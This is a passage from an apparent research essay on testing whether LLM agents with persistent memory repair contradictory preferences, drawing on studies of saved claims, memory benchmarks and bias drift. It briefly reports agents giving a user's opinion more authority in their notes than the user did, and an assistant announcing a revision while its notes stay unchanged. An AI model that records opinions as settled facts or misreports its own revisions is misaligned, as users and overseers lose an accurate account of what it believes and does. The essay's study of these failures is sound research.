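Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether a written claim persists. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat, such as that discarding possessions is never right. The researchers then deleted the conversation and started a new one, carrying over only the notes the agent had chosen to write. Across 16 models and both frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't.

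Agents chose which claims to save, so they may have saved the ones they were already likely to rely on. An intervention gives some support to the idea that saving a claim increases later reliance on it. In Hermes-Agent with one model, a strong instruction not to save such claims reduced the share saved from 22.8% to 14.2%, and later reliance fell from 35.3% to 29.3%.

The claims came from users, so these results don't measure self-repair, but two of them matter for testing it. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact. An assistant that tentatively prefers A to C "for this budget" could likewise record that preference as a general rule. Correcting the notes also worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. On follow-up questions in the same subject area, Hermes-Agent's reliance on the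 claim fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to edit the note. An assistant that announces a revision without changing its notes may keep following the old ones.

### Why memory benchmarks don't settle the question

Most tests of agent memory measure how well agents remember and update facts. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found that two collections of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, accounted for 62% of benchmark use. They also ran a conflict-resolution test, in which the agent has to use current information when older information contradicts it. The same model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored between 0.24 and 0.44 depending on which of ten kinds of memory it used.

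An agent can score perfectly on updating facts without ever repairing a commitment. To update a fact, it only has to keep the newer entry. If a user lived in Lisbon and now lives in Oslo, it keeps Oslo. This rule doesn't detect the charity circle, because "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" concern three different pairs and none of them replaces another. It would also be a poor way to break the circle, since a preference isn't better just because it's more recent.

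*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gets closer by testing agents on conflicts that their stored information can't resolve. It scores whether an agent notices the conflict, reasons about where it came from, expresses suitable confidence and asks for the information it needs. Agents were weakest at asking for clarification. These scores are useful for measuring detection, but an agent may answer well without resolving the conflict, and a repair would require it to give up at least one of the conflicting claims.

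The wipe condition is also unusual in this literature. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found much more work on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. They say the rarest capability is rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier state.

### Telling repair from drift

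An agent's choices can also change because it accumulates memories. In a study in *Shachi* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o mini took part in a simulated social network or a simulated economy, then carried their memories into a test of cognitive biases. The two kinds of memory shifted the agents' biases in different ways. For instance, memories of the social network strengthened favouritism toward the agent's own group. These changes persisted from one task to the next even though no agent had repaired anything.

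Drift can even remove contradictions. Reversing any one preference in a circle of three breaks the circle, but reversing one of the three preferences in a consistent ranking creates a circle only if it is the one between the top and bottom options. Suppose random drift reversed exactly one preference in each of the 1,000 sets. All 300 circles would disappear, so an experimenter who followed only those sets would report complete success. But about 233 of the other 700 sets would become circular, so the overall rate would fall from 30% to 23%.

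The experimenter should therefore count new contradictions as well as resolved ones. In the invented test, the fall to 10% might consist of 215 circles resolved and 15 created, or about 7 created for every 100 resolved. Random drift creates about 78 for every 100 resolved. More drift would move the rate toward 25%, the level expected from coin flips, so it can't explain a fall to 10%.

Systematic drift could look like a repair. An assistant that spends a month reading cost reports may fill its memory with notes about cost and start ranking every charity by cost per life saved. The circles would then disappear without the assistant ever noticing one. Keeping, wiping and transplanting the whole memory would give the same results as for a repair, so the protocol transplants only the notes about revisions. As a further check, the experimenter deletes only the notes that record a revision from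 one copy of the assistant, and an equal length of other notes from another. The circles should return mainly in the first copy if the assistant repaired itself, and mainly in the second if its reading changed it.

A genuine revision can still do harm elsewhere. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) examines lessons that agents write after a task, and counts a lesson as unsafe if it helps in similar cases but causes large harm in others. Testing lessons before saving them exposed some of the unsafe ones, and narrowing the scope of lessons rescued some that were useful but too broad. For example, the charity assistant might settle all three of its circular rankings with the rule "always fund whichever charity costs least per life saved", but this rule would contradict its stated commitment to put emergencies first. The experimenter should therefore count contradictions across all the commitments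 measured at the start, including contradictions between the assistant's statements and its spending.

A repair can also be tested for entrenchment. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes that a system that asserts something should keep asserting it unless new information changes the matter. Suppose the assistant has recorded in a note that it ranks A above C because A reaches more people. In new sessions, the experimenter gives some copies a reliable report that A's figures were wrong, and others an equally long report about A's new offices. If the assistant still holds its revision for the recorded reason, it should reconsider after the first report and keep its ranking after the second. If it keeps A above C in both cases, it may only be following an old note.
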